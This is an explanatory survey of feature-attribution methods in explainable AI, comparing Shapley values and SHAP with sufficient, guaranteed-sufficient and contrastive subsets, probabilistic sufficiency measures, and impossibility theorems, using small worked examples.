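Camburu and colleagues argue that characteristics seen on simple models are likely to persist in complex ones, because neural networks sometimes rely on simple combinations of words. That is plausible, but made-up reviews can only show that these failures are possible, not how often they occur with trained networks.

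### Subsets for the four small functions

The small functions with identical Shapley values are a useful test for sufficient subsets. As before, both features are 1 in the input and 0 in the baseline.

| Function | Output | Shapley values | Minimal sufficient subsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 0.5, 0.5 | {a, b} |
| OR | 1 | 0.5, 0.5 | {a} and {b} |
| Sum | 1 | 0.5, 0.5 | {a, b} |
| Exclusive or | 0 | 0, 0 | the empty set |
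| Always 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | the empty set |

Minimal sufficient subsets distinguish AND from OR. For the lender in the earlier example, they show whether an applicant needed both a steady income and a clean credit record, or whether either one would have been enough. But they don't distinguish AND from the sum. Both features are needed to reach the full output of 1 under either function, so the subset is the same, even though one feature alone gives 0 under AND and 0.5 under the sum.

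A looser match changes which functions have the same minimal sufficient subsets. If the lender approves anyone with a rating of at least 0.5, either feature alone is enough under the sum, as it is under OR.

Exclusive or outputs 0 for both this input and the baseline, so no features are needed to reproduce the output. The empty set is therefore a correct minimal sufficient subset, but for this input neither it nor the Shapley values distinguish exclusive or from a function that always outputs 0.

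If v is always 0 or 1, never falls when a feature is added, and is 1 for the full input, then the full list of minimal sufficient subsets determines the whole value function, because v(S) is 1 exactly when S contains one of them. Shapley values can leave out this information. With three features at 1, they are ⅓ each for AND, OR and majority vote, although the three functions have different minimal sufficient subsets. However, the list of subsets can be very long. A majority vote of 21 features has 352,716 minimal sufficient subsets.

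### How sufficient input subsets are found

Checking every subset is infeasible for a text of any length. Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *What made you do this?*, describe a cheaper search for what they call sufficient input subsets. It works on any model whose decision amounts to an output at or above a threshold, and it needs no access to the model's internals. The procedure is:

1. Mask each word in turn and see which loss leaves the output highest. Mask that word permanently, and repeat with the remaining words until none are left.
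2. Starting from a fully masked text, restore the words in reverse order, so that the last word masked comes back first. Stop when the output reaches the threshold. The restored words form the first subset.
3. Mask that subset in the original text and search the remaining words in the same way. Stop when they no longer reach the threshold together.

For the review "The movie was nice, in fact, it was very good" and a threshold of 0.9, the search masks "nice" before "very" and "good", because the output stays at 0.9 without it. It then masks "very" before "good", because "good" alone still gives 0.6. In the second step, the search restores "good", which gives 0.6, and then "very", which gives 0.9. These two words form the first subset. The search ends there because the rest of the review reaches only 0.7.

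With a threshold of 0.5, the same search returns "good" and then "nice", as two separate subsets.

Carter and colleagues start from the full text and mask words because this handles interactions better. A search that started from nothing and added the most helpful word would get stuck on AND, because neither feature changes the output alone. They continue this first step until every word is masked, even after the output falls below the threshold, because it may rise again. For one image of a handwritten 9, stopping when the output first fell below the threshold gave a much larger set of pixels than the full search, although the network's confidence was about 70% for both sets.

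The procedure provably distinguishes generalised versions of OR and AND. In the OR case, the output is the maximum of several feature groups' scores, and each group can reach the threshold alone but only with all its features. The procedure then returns each group as a separate subset. In the AND case, the output is the minimum of those scores, and the procedure returns one subset containing all the groups.

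Finding k sufficient subsets of an input with p features takes on the order of p²k runs of the model. The subsets are only approximately minimal. Carter and colleagues prove that no single feature can be dropped from a subset, but the remaining features might still be sufficient if two are dropped at once. This can happen with a double negative, where removing one negation reverses the meaning and removing both restores it. If the baseline already meets the threshold, as it does for an output of 0 under exclusive or, the method returns nothing. Carter and colleagues defend this by arguing that it is hard to say which part of an input caused a default decision.

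### What the subsets showed in trained networks

Carter and colleagues applied the method to an LSTM that rated the aroma of beers from written reviews. They masked words by replacing their embeddings with the average embedding, which changed the predictions about as little as substituting a random word did, and less than substituting zeros. For confident predictions, the median sufficient subset was 3.9% of the text, and most reviews had only one or two such subsets.

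Carter and colleagues then built sufficient subsets from salience scores by restoring the highest-scoring words first until the output reached the threshold. The median subset was 7.7% of the text with integrated gradients and 7.2% with LIME. In the worst cases, the subsets took up 89.7% and 84.0% of the review, against 17.3% for the backward search. So a ranking of single words can be a poor guide to which words are enough together. However, the comparison put integrated gradients at a disadvantage, because they ranked words by the size of their scores and ignored the sign, so words that counted against the prediction could be restored early.

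Subsets from many reviews also gave clues to the model logic. Among those behind negative ratings, "vomit" alone occurred 16 times, "awful" 15 times and a repeated "skunky" 9 times. Carter and colleagues also compared the LSTM with a convolutional network that was about equally accurate. Subsets from one network were usually not enough for the other. Some of the convolutional network's subsets were general praise, such as "delicious" or "very nice", which suggests that it was worse at telling aroma from other qualities. These findings help show what the networks rely on, but as with salience scores, a person has to infer the rule from the examples.

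### Methods that learn to choose features

*Learning to Explain* (2018) introduced L2X, which trains a neural network to choose the k features that carry the most information about the model's output, where the user sets k. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) describes how a second network, trained at the same time, learns to match the original model's predictions from the chosen features alone. After training, L2X can explain new inputs without a separate search for each one.

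In her thesis, Camburu calls L2X's fixed subset size a major limitation. With k = 1, L2X cannot return both "very" and "good" for the second film review, and with k = 2 it has to add an unnecessary word to "nice" for the first. INVASE, a later method, lets the size vary from one input to another, but like L2X it returns only one subset for each input.

Another risk is that a network that selects words for a second network can develop a private code with it. In Camburu's example, the first network passes on only "very" when the review contains "very good", and only "not" when it contains "not good". The second network has learned to output 1 for "very" and −0.8 for "not". The word "good" is crucial in both cases, but the explanation never shows it.

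This is easy to check by feeding only the selected words to the whole system and seeing whether the output stays the same. In this example, "very" alone gives 0, so it is not sufficient. For L2X, the equivalent test is to run the chosen words through the original model, because the second network's success with them doesn't show that the original model would make the same prediction.

### When a method returns only some of the subsets

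A method that returns only one sufficient subset can make OR look as if it depends on a single feature. The lender's applicant might see only "steady income" and conclude that the clean credit record didn't matter, even though that record alone would have secured the same rating.

Carter and colleagues' method returns several subsets, but no two can share a feature. This keeps the search manageable and the explanation short. But for "Tastes good, refreshing", the method finds "Tastes" with either "good" or "refreshing" and then stops, because it can't use "Tastes" again. The explanation therefore omits the other word, which would also have been sufficient with "Tastes".

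This loss can make two different functions indistinguishable. When three features a, b and c all equal 1, a majority vote has the minimal sufficient subsets {a, b}, {a, c} and {b, c}, but a search for disjoint subsets returns only one of them, such as {a, b}. The search also returns {a, b} for a function that requires a and b and ignores c. Shapley values distinguish the two functions, since each feature gets ⅓ in the majority vote, while a and b get ½ each and c gets 0 in the other function.

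### Whether one of the explanations is the right one

Camburu and colleagues call both kinds of explanation "ground truth" and leave the choice to users. They cite the min(1, 3) example from Sundararajan and colleagues as an earlier hint of this view. The example doesn't really fit, because it contrasts integrated gradients, which credit only the 1, with Shapley values, which credit both numbers. With a baseline of 0, each number alone gives a minimum of 0, so the minimal sufficient subset contains both numbers, the same features that the Shapley values credit.

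The baseline also explains much of the intuition that only the 1 matters. If the second number's baseline is 2 instead of 0, the first number is always the smaller one, so integrated gradients and Shapley values both give the first number all the credit, and it is sufficient on its own.

Shapley values and minimal sufficient subsets conflict when the output is a maximum. Lundberg and Lee told people a story about three men who earned money according to the best score any of them got in a quiz. The men got 5, 4 and 0 questions right, so they earned $5. The Shapley values are $3, $2 and $0. The second man adds $4 if he is included before the first man and nothing otherwise, which averages $2. But the minimal sufficient subset contains only the first man.

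Lundberg and Lee asked participants to divide the credit among the men, and the most common answer agreed with the Shapley values. They took this as support for SHAP. Camburu and colleagues object that Lundberg and Lee's paper implies there is only one correct explanation. They also wrongly say that it doesn't report the number of participants, which a figure caption gives as 52.

A better objection is that the task favoured one answer. Dividing money encourages people to think about fairness, which Shapley values were designed for. If participants had been asked whose score determined the $5, they might well have named only the first man. The study shows how people share credit, but it can't settle which explanation of the function is correct.

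Nor does the uniqueness theorem for Shapley values decide the matter, since it doesn't cover sufficient subsets.

The claim that both explanations can be correct is convincing in a limited sense. "Nice has an average contribution of 0.367" and "very good is enough for 0.9" are both true of the same table of outputs, and they don't conflict because they describe different properties of it. But "ground truth" suggests a true account of how the model reached its prediction. The credit for "Tastes" in a rating of smell is a correct average, and the second "amazing" does belong to a sufficient subset, yet both give a false impression of what the model did with the actual review.

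### Reporting both

Since the two explanations fail in different places, Camburu and colleagues suggest that using them together might help. It does for "The movie was good, it was actually nice". The subset shows that "nice" alone gives 0.7, so "good" adds 0 when it comes after "nice". The Shapley value of "good", 0.3, is the average of that 0 and what "good" adds when it comes first, which must therefore be 0.6. If the reader also knows that the output without either word is 0, the two explanations determine the whole value function.

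This doesn't extend far beyond two features. For the second film review, fixing the output for the empty review leaves seven free values. The Shapley values give three equations and the subset gives one more, so three dimensions remain undetermined.

Camburu and colleagues also argue that a reader with both explanations could infer that "good smell" and "bad taste" cancel in the beer review. The subset shows that these four words have no net effect once "amazing appearance" is present, and the scores show that they matter in some partial reviews. Together these suggest a cancellation, but the reader has to use their knowledge of English to pair "good" with "smell" and "bad" with "taste", since neither explanation shows which words belong together.

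Even with two features, Shapley values and minimal sufficient subsets together can fail to distinguish between models. AND and the sum, for example, have the same Shapley values and the same minimal sufficient subset. Another example is Lundberg and Lee's sickness score, which is 5 if a patient has only a fever or only a cough, but 2 if the patient has both. For a patient with both, each symptom has a Shapley value of (5 − 3) ÷ 2 = 1, and the minimal sufficient subset contains both symptoms. A model that adds one point per symptom gives the same Shapley values and minimal sufficient subset for this patient. But curing the cough lowers the score from 2 to 1 in that model, whereas it raises the score to 5 in Lundberg and Lee's example.

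## Subsets that guarantee a prediction, compared with Shapley values

Occlusion tests a set of features against only one way of filling in the rest. "Tastes" and the second "amazing" in the beer review counted as sufficient under this test. A stricter test holds the chosen features fixed and requires the same prediction whatever values the others take. A guaranteed sufficient subset is a minimal set of features that passes this stricter test. Researchers who explain models with formal logic call it an abductive explanation.

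### What a guarantee requires

Let x be the input and f(x) the model's prediction. A set S guarantees the prediction if

f(z) = f(x) for every input z that has the same values as x on the features in S

"Every input" means every combination of values the features can take, including those that never occur in the data. For models that output numbers, *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) allows the output to vary within a chosen tolerance.

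For exclusive or, a subset can pass the occlusion test without guaranteeing the prediction. At (1, 1) the output is 0, and the empty set passes the test but doesn't guarantee that output, because the input (1, 0) gives 1. Fixing one feature isn't enough either, so the only guaranteed sufficient subset is {a, b}.

If a set of features guarantees the prediction, adding another feature can't break the guarantee, because fewer inputs are left to check. So testing the removal of each feature on its own is enough to confirm that a set is minimal. This shortcut fails for occlusion, as double negatives show.

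### Changes that would alter the prediction

A contrastive subset is a minimal set of features whose values can be changed to alter the prediction while all other features stay fixed.

If the lender accepts either a steady income (a) or a clean credit record (b), an applicant with both loses the top rating only if both change, so the only contrastive subset is {a, b}. If the lender requires both, changing either one is enough to lose the rating, so the contrastive subsets are {a} and {b}.

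| Function | Output at (1, 1) | Guaranteed sufficient subsets | Contrastive subsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | {a, b} | {a} and {b} |
| OR | 1 | {a} and {b} | {a, b} |
| Sum | 1 | {a, b} | {a} and {b} |
| Exclusive or | 0 | {a, b} | {a} and {b} |
| Always 0 | 0 | the empty set | none |

AND, the sum and exclusive or have the same subsets in both columns, so even a complete list of the subsets that guarantee a prediction doesn't determine which rule the model follows.

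The list of guaranteed sufficient subsets and the list of contrastive subsets determine each other. A guaranteed sufficient subset must include at least one feature from every contrastive subset. Otherwise, all the features in some contrastive subset would be free to change, which could alter the prediction. Conversely, any set that includes a feature from every contrastive subset guarantees the prediction, because fixing those features blocks every change that could alter the prediction. The guaranteed sufficient subsets are therefore the minimal sets that "hit" every contrastive subset, and the contrastive subsets are the minimal sets that hit every guaranteed sufficient subset. This is called hitting-set duality, and Létoffé and colleagues trace it to Reiter's work in the 1980s on diagnosing faulty systems. Programs use it to compute one list from the other.

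A feature is relevant to a prediction if it belongs to at least one guaranteed sufficient subset, and irrelevant otherwise. By the duality, the relevant features are also the ones that appear in contrastive subsets. Relevance applies to a single prediction, so a feature can be irrelevant for one input and determine the output for another.

### A feature that fixes the output and scores zero

Relevance and SHAP scores can disagree completely. Let a and b each be 0 or 1, with all four inputs equally likely, and define f as follows:

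- f = 1 whenever a = 1
- f(0, 1) = 0
- f(0, 0) = 4

At the input (1, 1), the output is 1. Fixing a guarantees that output whatever b is, but fixing b does not, because f(0, 1) is 0. So {a} is the only guaranteed sufficient subset, and b is irrelevant.

For the SHAP scores, v(S) is the average output over the inputs that agree with (1, 1) on S:

| Features fixed at 1 | Outputs averaged | v |
|---|---|---|
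| none | 1, 1, 0, 4 | 1.5 |
| a | 1, 1 | 1 |
| b | 1, 0 | 0.5 |
| a, b | 1 | 1 |

Feature a contributes −0.5 when it comes first and +0.5 when it comes second, so its score is 0. Feature b contributes −1 when it comes first and 0 when it comes second, so its score is −0.5. The Shapley values therefore assign all the credit to b, which is irrelevant, even though a determines the output.

*The Explanation Game* (Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé, 2025) describes a family of functions that includes this one. Each outputs 1 when a is 1, 1 + 2k for the input (0, 1) and 1 − 6k for (0, 0), where k is any nonzero number. Whatever the value of k, feature a scores 0 and feature b scores k. With k = 100, b would score 100, although a would still guarantee the output.

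### Huang and Marques-Silva's case against SHAP

Xuanxiang Huang and Joao Marques-Silva, who work on logic-based explanation, have used such examples since 2023 to argue that SHAP scores mislead. In one example, a hypothetical college uses a decision tree to predict how many extracurricular activities a student will take up. The tree has three features: whether she is an honours student, whether her family lives in a city, and which of three subjects she studies. It predicts 1 for every honours student and 0, 4 or 7 for everyone else.

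For an honours science student from a city, honours status alone guarantees the prediction of 1. Yet in Létoffé and colleagues' full calculation, honours status has a Shapley value of 0, the city 0.083 and the subject −0.5. The subject's value is negative because the tree predicts 0 for science students without honours, so fixing the subject lowers the average output from about 1.42 to 0.5.

The criticism broadened over four papers in 2023. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* judged the SHAP tool unreliable after comparing its rankings with exact Shapley values, then found that the exact values also credited irrelevant features. *Explainability is NOT a Game* called Shapley values for explainability "fundamentally flawed", partly because they count feature sets that the paper argues should be excluded. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* proved that irrelevant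 features can outrank relevant ones in yes-or-no functions with any number of variables. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* added results on publicly available decision trees.

The most extreme version of the problem cannot occur when a function outputs only 0 or 1. If one feature alone guarantees an output of 1, adding it always brings the average output to 1. This never lowers the average, and it raises the average when the feature is added first, so the feature's score is positive. By the same reasoning, a feature that alone guarantees an output of 0 has a negative score.

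But an irrelevant feature can still get the score with the largest magnitude. Suppose a bank approves every existing customer, and approves new customers only if they pass three checks. All combinations of the four features are equally likely, and the applicant is a new customer who passes all three checks. The three checks form the only minimal subset that guarantees approval, so being a new customer is irrelevant. Its Shapley value is −0.266, while each check has a value of 0.234.

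Because decision trees with a handful of outputs might seem too artificial to some people, Marques-Silva and colleagues also give a model whose two inputs, a and b, can be any numbers from −0.5 to 1.5. It outputs a if a is at least 0.5. Otherwise it outputs b + 1 if b is at least 0.5, and b − 2 if it is not. At (1, 1), fixing a guarantees an output of 1, but a has a Shapley value of 0 and b has a Shapley value of 0.5. This model's output has sudden jumps, so Létoffé and colleagues also present a continuous model that has the same Shapley values and a limit on how fast its output can change.

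In this work, scores are misleading if they are zero for a relevant feature or nonzero for an irrelevant one. The examples prove that SHAP scores can fail this standard, but not that an explanation has to meet it.

### What the scores measure instead

SHAP scores describe shifts in the average output. In the two-feature example, b shifts that average from 1.5 to 0.5. In the bank example, existing customers need no checks, so learning that an applicant is new lowers the probability of approval from 0.5625 to 0.125, which explains the negative score. The applicant was approved despite this disadvantage. The score reflects it, but a guaranteed sufficient subset leaves it out.

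A feature with a score of zero can still have influenced the prediction, since its contributions may cancel. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2024) takes the reading of zero as "no contribution" from a 2010 paper by Strumbelj and Kononenko, who used Shapley values to explain models before SHAP existed. The criticism therefore applies to an interpretation that researchers have actually used.

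*Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (Watson, Gultchin and colleagues, 2021), which predates the dispute, offers better support for SHAP. It considers models that output 0 or 1. If the prediction is 1, v(S) is the probability that the model still predicts 1 when the features in S are fixed and the others vary at random. A Shapley value is then a feature's average contribution to that probability. This gives it a clear meaning in terms of sufficiency, though only on average.

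That result doesn't cover the two-feature example, where the outputs are 0, 1 and 4. But if we instead explain whether the output is 1, the ordinary SHAP calculation gives 0.5 to a and 0 to b, which agrees with the guarantee. The original scores differed because they also reflected how far the other outputs were from 1.

In 2024 Létoffé and colleagues tested this change on six small decision trees from Huang and Marques-Silva's earlier work. They recorded a mismatch whenever an irrelevant feature had a larger absolute score than a relevant one. The ordinary SHAP tool produced mismatches on 43 of the 112 possible inputs, and the modified version produced none. The trees came from papers written to show SHAP's failures, so these results don't show how often it fails in practice. The change also doesn't always work. It leaves the bank's scores the same because the bank's outputs are already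 0 and 1.

SHAP scores also depend on how common each input is. If b were 1 in three quarters of cases instead of half, the scores in the two-feature example would be 0.25 for a and −0.25 for b, but the guarantee would be the same. This dependence may be useful to someone who wants to know what usually happens, but it makes SHAP unsuitable for showing what must happen.

Létoffé and colleagues quote other researchers who defend SHAP differently, by citing its "demonstrated effectiveness", its part in discoveries published in leading journals, and the more than 34,000 citations of Lundberg and Lee's paper by May 2025. Létoffé's group replies that popularity cannot establish rigour, and wants researchers to reassess the most significant conclusions based on SHAP. Reassessment is reasonable for any study that took a low score as proof that a feature didn't matter, but less pressing for studies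 that used the scores to find promising features and then tested those features in some other way.

### Changing the value function

The critics no longer blame Shapley values themselves. They now blame the value function, and they propose a new one:

v(S) = 1 if S guarantees the prediction, and 0 otherwise

The rest of the calculation stays the same. In each ordering of the features, the feature that turns an insufficient set into a sufficient one gets the credit. Shapley and Shubik used the same idea in 1954 to measure voting power, giving a voter credit for turning a losing coalition into a winning one.

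In the two-feature example, a completes a sufficient set in both orders, so the scores are 1 for a and 0 for b. For the bank's applicant, each check gets ⅓ and being a new customer gets 0. Létoffé and colleagues proved in 2024 that a feature's new score is zero exactly when the feature is irrelevant, and that changing the values of the other outputs doesn't affect the scores as long as those values still differ from the predicted one.

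The repair makes scores agree with relevance, but the scores still don't show the model's logic. Under AND, each feature completes a sufficient set only when it is added second, and under OR only when it is added first. Both functions therefore give each feature a score of 0.5. So do the sum and exclusive or, because {a, b} is their only guaranteed sufficient subset. Ordinary SHAP scores with equally likely inputs are better here because they differ for all four functions.

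A theorem in the 2024 paper explains why AND and OR must get the same scores. It states that the scores stay the same if v instead tests whether changing S could alter the prediction. The contrastive subsets of AND are the guaranteed sufficient subsets of OR, and vice versa. The same result holds for any two models whose lists are swapped in this way, however many features they have.

In 2025, Marques-Silva and colleagues built nuSHAP, a tool that estimates the new scores. It draws random orders of the features, adds the features one at a time and credits the one that completes a sufficient set. Proving a guarantee at every step would take too long for a large model, so nuSHAP checks a sample of inputs. It treats a set as sufficient if every sampled input with the same values for those features gets the same prediction.

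They acknowledge that these explanations are exact only for the sample, yet they describe nuSHAP as "guaranteed not to mislead". The two-feature example shows why that claim is too strong. If the sample lacks the input (0, 1), nothing in it shows that b alone is insufficient, so the tool would give b a score of 0.5 even though b is irrelevant to the model's prediction.

They also compared SHAP's and nuSHAP's rankings of the most important features on ten tabular datasets and one set of handwritten digits. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average agreement ranged from 0.84 for a dataset of iris flowers to 0.0 for the digits. They concluded that SHAP's rankings were misleading in almost all the tests. But the comparison treats nuSHAP's ranking as the right answer, so it only measures how often the two definitions disagree.

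### The cost of a guarantee

A single unusual input can invalidate a guarantee, so guaranteed sufficient subsets can be large. In the film-review model, "nice" was enough under occlusion for the 0.7 given to "The movie was good, it was actually nice". But if the other words can be replaced with any words, the replacements could include "very good" and raise the output to 0.9.

A guaranteed sufficient subset has to prevent this. If the model ignores punctuation, the subset must fix "nice", the first "was" (otherwise "very" could appear before "good") and three more words, for a total of five of the eight. There are six ways to choose them. Every word in the review, even "The", belongs to at least one of the six subsets and is therefore relevant. The repaired Shapley values give the first "was" the same score as "nice".

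This is a serious problem for relevance as a standard of importance, at least for text. A tolerance of 0.2 would solve it in this example, because every review that contains "nice" gets 0.7 or 0.9. But the explanation would then no longer distinguish those two ratings.

The number of subsets can also be a problem. A majority vote of 21 features has hundreds of thousands of guaranteed sufficient subsets, the same number as under occlusion. Most programs look for just one, which may not be the smallest. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where the second and third features together form a minimal subset, although the first feature alone would also be enough.

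Finding even one subset can be done quickly for some simple classifiers, but it is computationally hard for random forests and neural networks. The repaired Shapley values are even harder to compute. In 2024 Létoffé and colleagues proved that computing them is NP-hard for a class of logical circuits whose ordinary SHAP scores can be computed efficiently. Every known method for solving an NP-hard problem has a running time that grows very rapidly with input size in the worst case.

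The standard procedure for a neural network starts with all the features fixed and frees them one by one. Each time, a verifier (a program that proves properties of networks) searches for an input that changes the prediction. If there is none, the feature stays free; otherwise, it is fixed again. The order in which the procedure tries the features affects the size of the final subset and the running time.

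To make the search manageable, researchers usually consider only inputs close to the original. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) and FAME both define their guarantees this way. For an image, the chosen pixels guarantee the label only for small changes to the other pixels. The label might still change if the other pixels were blacked out, as in occlusion tests.

Even these limited guarantees take a long time to compute. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) reports about 45 minutes per image for a small network that reads handwritten digits, and more than seven hours for a larger one on CIFAR-10, a collection of colour photographs 32 pixels wide. The paper proposes a looser definition, under which a subset only has to be as small as a given verifier can establish. The resulting subsets were less than 3% larger but much faster to compute.

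FAME saves time by freeing many pixels at once. But two features may each be safe to free alone and not together, as with OR. FAME therefore calculates an upper limit on how much freeing a group of pixels could reduce the predicted class's lead, and frees the group only if that class is certain to stay ahead. The guarantee is sound, but because the limit may be too high, the subset may contain unnecessary pixels, which a second stage can remove. Boumazouza and colleagues say theirs are the first explanations of this kind for a ResNet, a common type of deep image network, on CIFAR-10.

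### Sufficiency and necessity as probabilities

Many of these costs come from insisting on every possible input. Watson and colleagues ask instead how often a set of feature values leads to the prediction. They define two quantities:

- The probability of sufficiency is the share of inputs with these feature values that get the prediction.
- The probability of necessity is the share of inputs with the prediction that have these feature values.

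For the small functions, with all four inputs equally likely, the results are:

| Function | Prediction at (1, 1) | Sufficiency of no features | Sufficiency of a = 1 | Sufficiency of a = 1 and b = 1 | Necessity of a = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| OR | 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Exclusive or | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

These numbers distinguish all three functions. They also show that under exclusive or, knowing a alone doesn't help predict the output. The sum would have the same row as AND, because the method only uses whether the output is 1, so it treats 0 and 0.5 the same.

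The LENS algorithm looks for the simplest sets whose probability of sufficiency reaches a chosen threshold, such as 0.9. It returns all of these sets and the share of cases with that prediction that they cover together. In one test, a network wrongly rated the text "read book forget movie" as positive. LENS found that "read", "forget" and "movie" were sufficient together and that replacing any one of them reversed the prediction. The three words therefore work in combination, at least for this text and the replacement word used, and three separate scores could not show this.

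Watson and colleagues also compared LENS with SHAP on loan applications and emails. For every size from one to nine features, the best set that LENS found had a higher probability of sufficiency than SHAP's top-ranked features. This is expected because LENS searches for this quantity and SHAP doesn't, but it is still a reason not to treat the top few SHAP features as a sufficient explanation. LENS is limited because it has to go through every combination of features. For the emails, Watson and colleagues reduced each message to about ten parts, such as the sender and the subject line, and they say the method can't handle images without similar preparation.

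*Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) uses average outputs in place of probabilities. A set is sufficient if fixing it keeps the average output close to the original output. It is necessary if removing it brings the average close to the baseline, which is the average with nothing fixed. The method looks for a small set that minimises

α × (distance from the original output) + (1 − α) × (distance from the baseline)

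where the first distance is measured with only the set fixed, and the second with everything except the set fixed. Setting α to 1 gives a purely sufficient set, and setting it to 0 gives a purely necessary one. With α at ½, the search also has a link to Shapley values. If the set and the remaining features are the only two players in the game, minimising this sum maximises a lower bound on the set's Shapley value.

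However, the average can match the prediction even when individual outputs differ widely. Suppose f(0, 0) in the two-feature example were 2 instead of 4. The average over all four inputs would then be 1, the same as the output at (1, 1). By this definition the empty set would be perfectly sufficient, even though half the inputs give 0 or 2.

The paper also applies the method to a network that detects bleeding in brain scans. In scans with several bleeds, the sufficient sets marked one or two but never all of them, while the necessary sets included at least part of every bleed. This resembles OR, where one feature is enough to produce the output but both must change to remove it. The paper also converts the scores from integrated gradients and three other methods into sets by keeping the highest-scoring pixels. Many of these sets were sufficient, but none of the four methods identified necessary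 ones. A doctor who assumed that such a set showed everything the network had detected could overlook the other bleeds.

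## Theorems on what scores allow one to infer

People usually read salience scores to draw a conclusion about the model. Liu and colleagues (2021), for example, used Shapley values to study the rules on who may join a clinical trial, and took values close to zero to mean that a rule had no effect on the trial's measure of survival. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) uses this case to introduce the general question of when a score supports a conclusion about what the model would do if a feature changed. Examples with small functions can show that such conclusions sometimes fail, but theorems can also show for which kinds of model they fail and what a reader would have to know for them to hold.

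### An inference as a hypothesis test

Bilodeau and colleagues ask how a model's output changes when one feature varies within a distance δ of its actual value and the input's other features stay fixed. For example, a loan applicant might want to know whether the output rises or falls as her income rises within that range.

She has two hypotheses, "rises" and "falls", and sees only the scores for her own application. She then applies some rule to them, such as "if income has a positive score, the output rises with income". The rule may also involve chance. Two numbers measure how good it is:

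- Specificity is the probability that she keeps the first hypothesis when it is true.
- Sensitivity is the probability that she rejects the first hypothesis when the second is true.

Both are worst cases over all the models that fit the hypothesis. If a rule works for almost every rising model but always fails for one, its specificity is 0.

In the theorem, "random guessing" means that sensitivity and specificity add up to 1. For example, a reader who ignores the scores and always rejects the first hypothesis has a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0, and one who tosses a coin has 0.5 for both.

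### Complete and linear methods

A method is complete if its scores add up to the model's output minus the average output over the baseline. It is linear, as used here, if each feature of an additive model gets the score that its own function would get alone. Together, the two properties determine the scores for every additive model, so all methods that have both give the same scores for these models.

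Integrated gradients have both properties, and so does SHAP with independent filling. Conditional filling can violate linearity, as it did when it credited body mass index in the mortality model. The theorem doesn't cover plain gradients or LIME, because they are not complete. It also doesn't cover the repaired Shapley values based on guarantees, which always add up to 1.

The theorem assumes that part of the baseline lies outside the neighbourhood the reader is asking about, which is normally true of a black image or a training set. It also assumes that, whatever a model does inside the neighbourhood, the class of possible models contains some that continue this behaviour outside it with two linear pieces. Neural networks of moderate size meet this second condition, at least if they use the common ReLU units, which make a network's output piecewise linear.

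Under these assumptions, any rule that uses only the scores from a complete and linear method satisfies

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

So no such rule has a better guarantee than random guessing. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) mistakenly describes the theorem as a proof that completeness and linearity cannot coexist. SHAP has both properties, and the theorem is about methods that have both. The paper's own result concerns a different problem, the instability of feature rankings when features are correlated.

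### Why the scores cannot settle the question

One feature is enough to show how the proof works. Let its value be 1, its baseline 0, and the neighbourhood the interval from 0.9 to 1.1. The model f ignores all other features, so they score 0, and this feature scores f(1) − f(0). The model is linear between the points in the table.

| Model | f(0) | f(0.9) | f(1) | f(1.1) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
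| Rising | 0 | 0.9 | 1 | 1.1 | 1 |
| Falling | 0 | 1.1 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Flat | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rising, higher start | 3 | 0.9 | 1 | 1.1 | −2 |

The rising, falling and flat models have the same output and the same scores, although they behave differently near the input. The two rising models behave identically near the input, but their scores have opposite signs. The score depends on the output at the baseline, which can change without affecting the model's behaviour near the input. A model can therefore combine any local behaviour with any score.

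A rule that uses only the scores must treat the rising and falling models alike, so it rejects "rises" with the same probability r for both. Its specificity is then at most 1 − r and its sensitivity at most r, so the two sum to at most 1.

Scores are a summary, so different models can share the same set of them. Bilodeau and colleagues prove the stronger result that, for any local behaviour the reader asks about, there are models with the same scores that differ in that behaviour.

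None of the four models in the table has interactions, so this loss of information is separate from the one that made AND and OR look alike. Adding pairwise interaction values would not help, because they are all zero for these models. Plots that recover the components of an additive model avoid this loss by using the scores of many inputs.

The table also suggests when a score does answer the question. If the baseline is the alternative the reader has in mind, such as the same application with an income of 1.1 instead of 1, completeness makes the score for income exactly the difference between the two outputs. The reader could also get this difference by running the model on both applications.

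### Three tasks

Bilodeau and colleagues apply the theorem to three tasks, each in a deliberately easy version.

The local question is whether a model's output responds to very small changes in a feature. Complete and linear methods can provably fail to answer this however small the neighbourhood is, while gradients succeed once it is small enough. That size depends on the model, so the printed result, which uses one size for a whole class of models, requires a limit on their curvature. For example, the functions 0 and Cx² both have a slope of zero at x = 0, but with a large enough C the second changes noticeably within any fixed distance.

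Recourse means finding out what a person should change to get a better outcome. In the easy version, the reader only has to decide whether raising the feature gives a higher output, on average, than lowering it. The reader can't decide this from a score of 1, because the rising and falling models show that a positive score doesn't imply that increasing the feature increases the output.

Searching for spurious features means checking whether the model uses something it should ignore, such as a watermark on an X-ray. The reader has to distinguish a model whose output stays the same when the feature changes from one whose output changes by at least ε. The flat and rising models have the same score, so the reader can't use it to tell them apart. If the rising model started at f(0) = 1, its score would be 0 even though its output depends on the feature. Liu and colleagues made this kind of inference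 about the trial rules.

### Average cases and trained networks

A worst-case theorem may show only that a rule fails on one contrived pair of models, and the rule could still work on every model that anyone trains. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also look at typical cases.

They start with the functions f(x) = axⁿ − x at the input x = 1, where a is drawn from a standard normal distribution. They report that the score and the slope have opposite signs at least a quarter of the time if the average of xⁿ over the baseline is between ½ and 1. For example, suppose n is 2 and the baseline is −0.8 or 0.8 with equal probability. The slope is 2a − 1 and the score is 0.36a − 1, so the signs differ when a is between 0.5 and 2.78, which happens about 31% of the time. However, the result also requires the baseline to average zero or close to zero. With a single baseline of 0.8, the signs differ only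 about 2% of the time.

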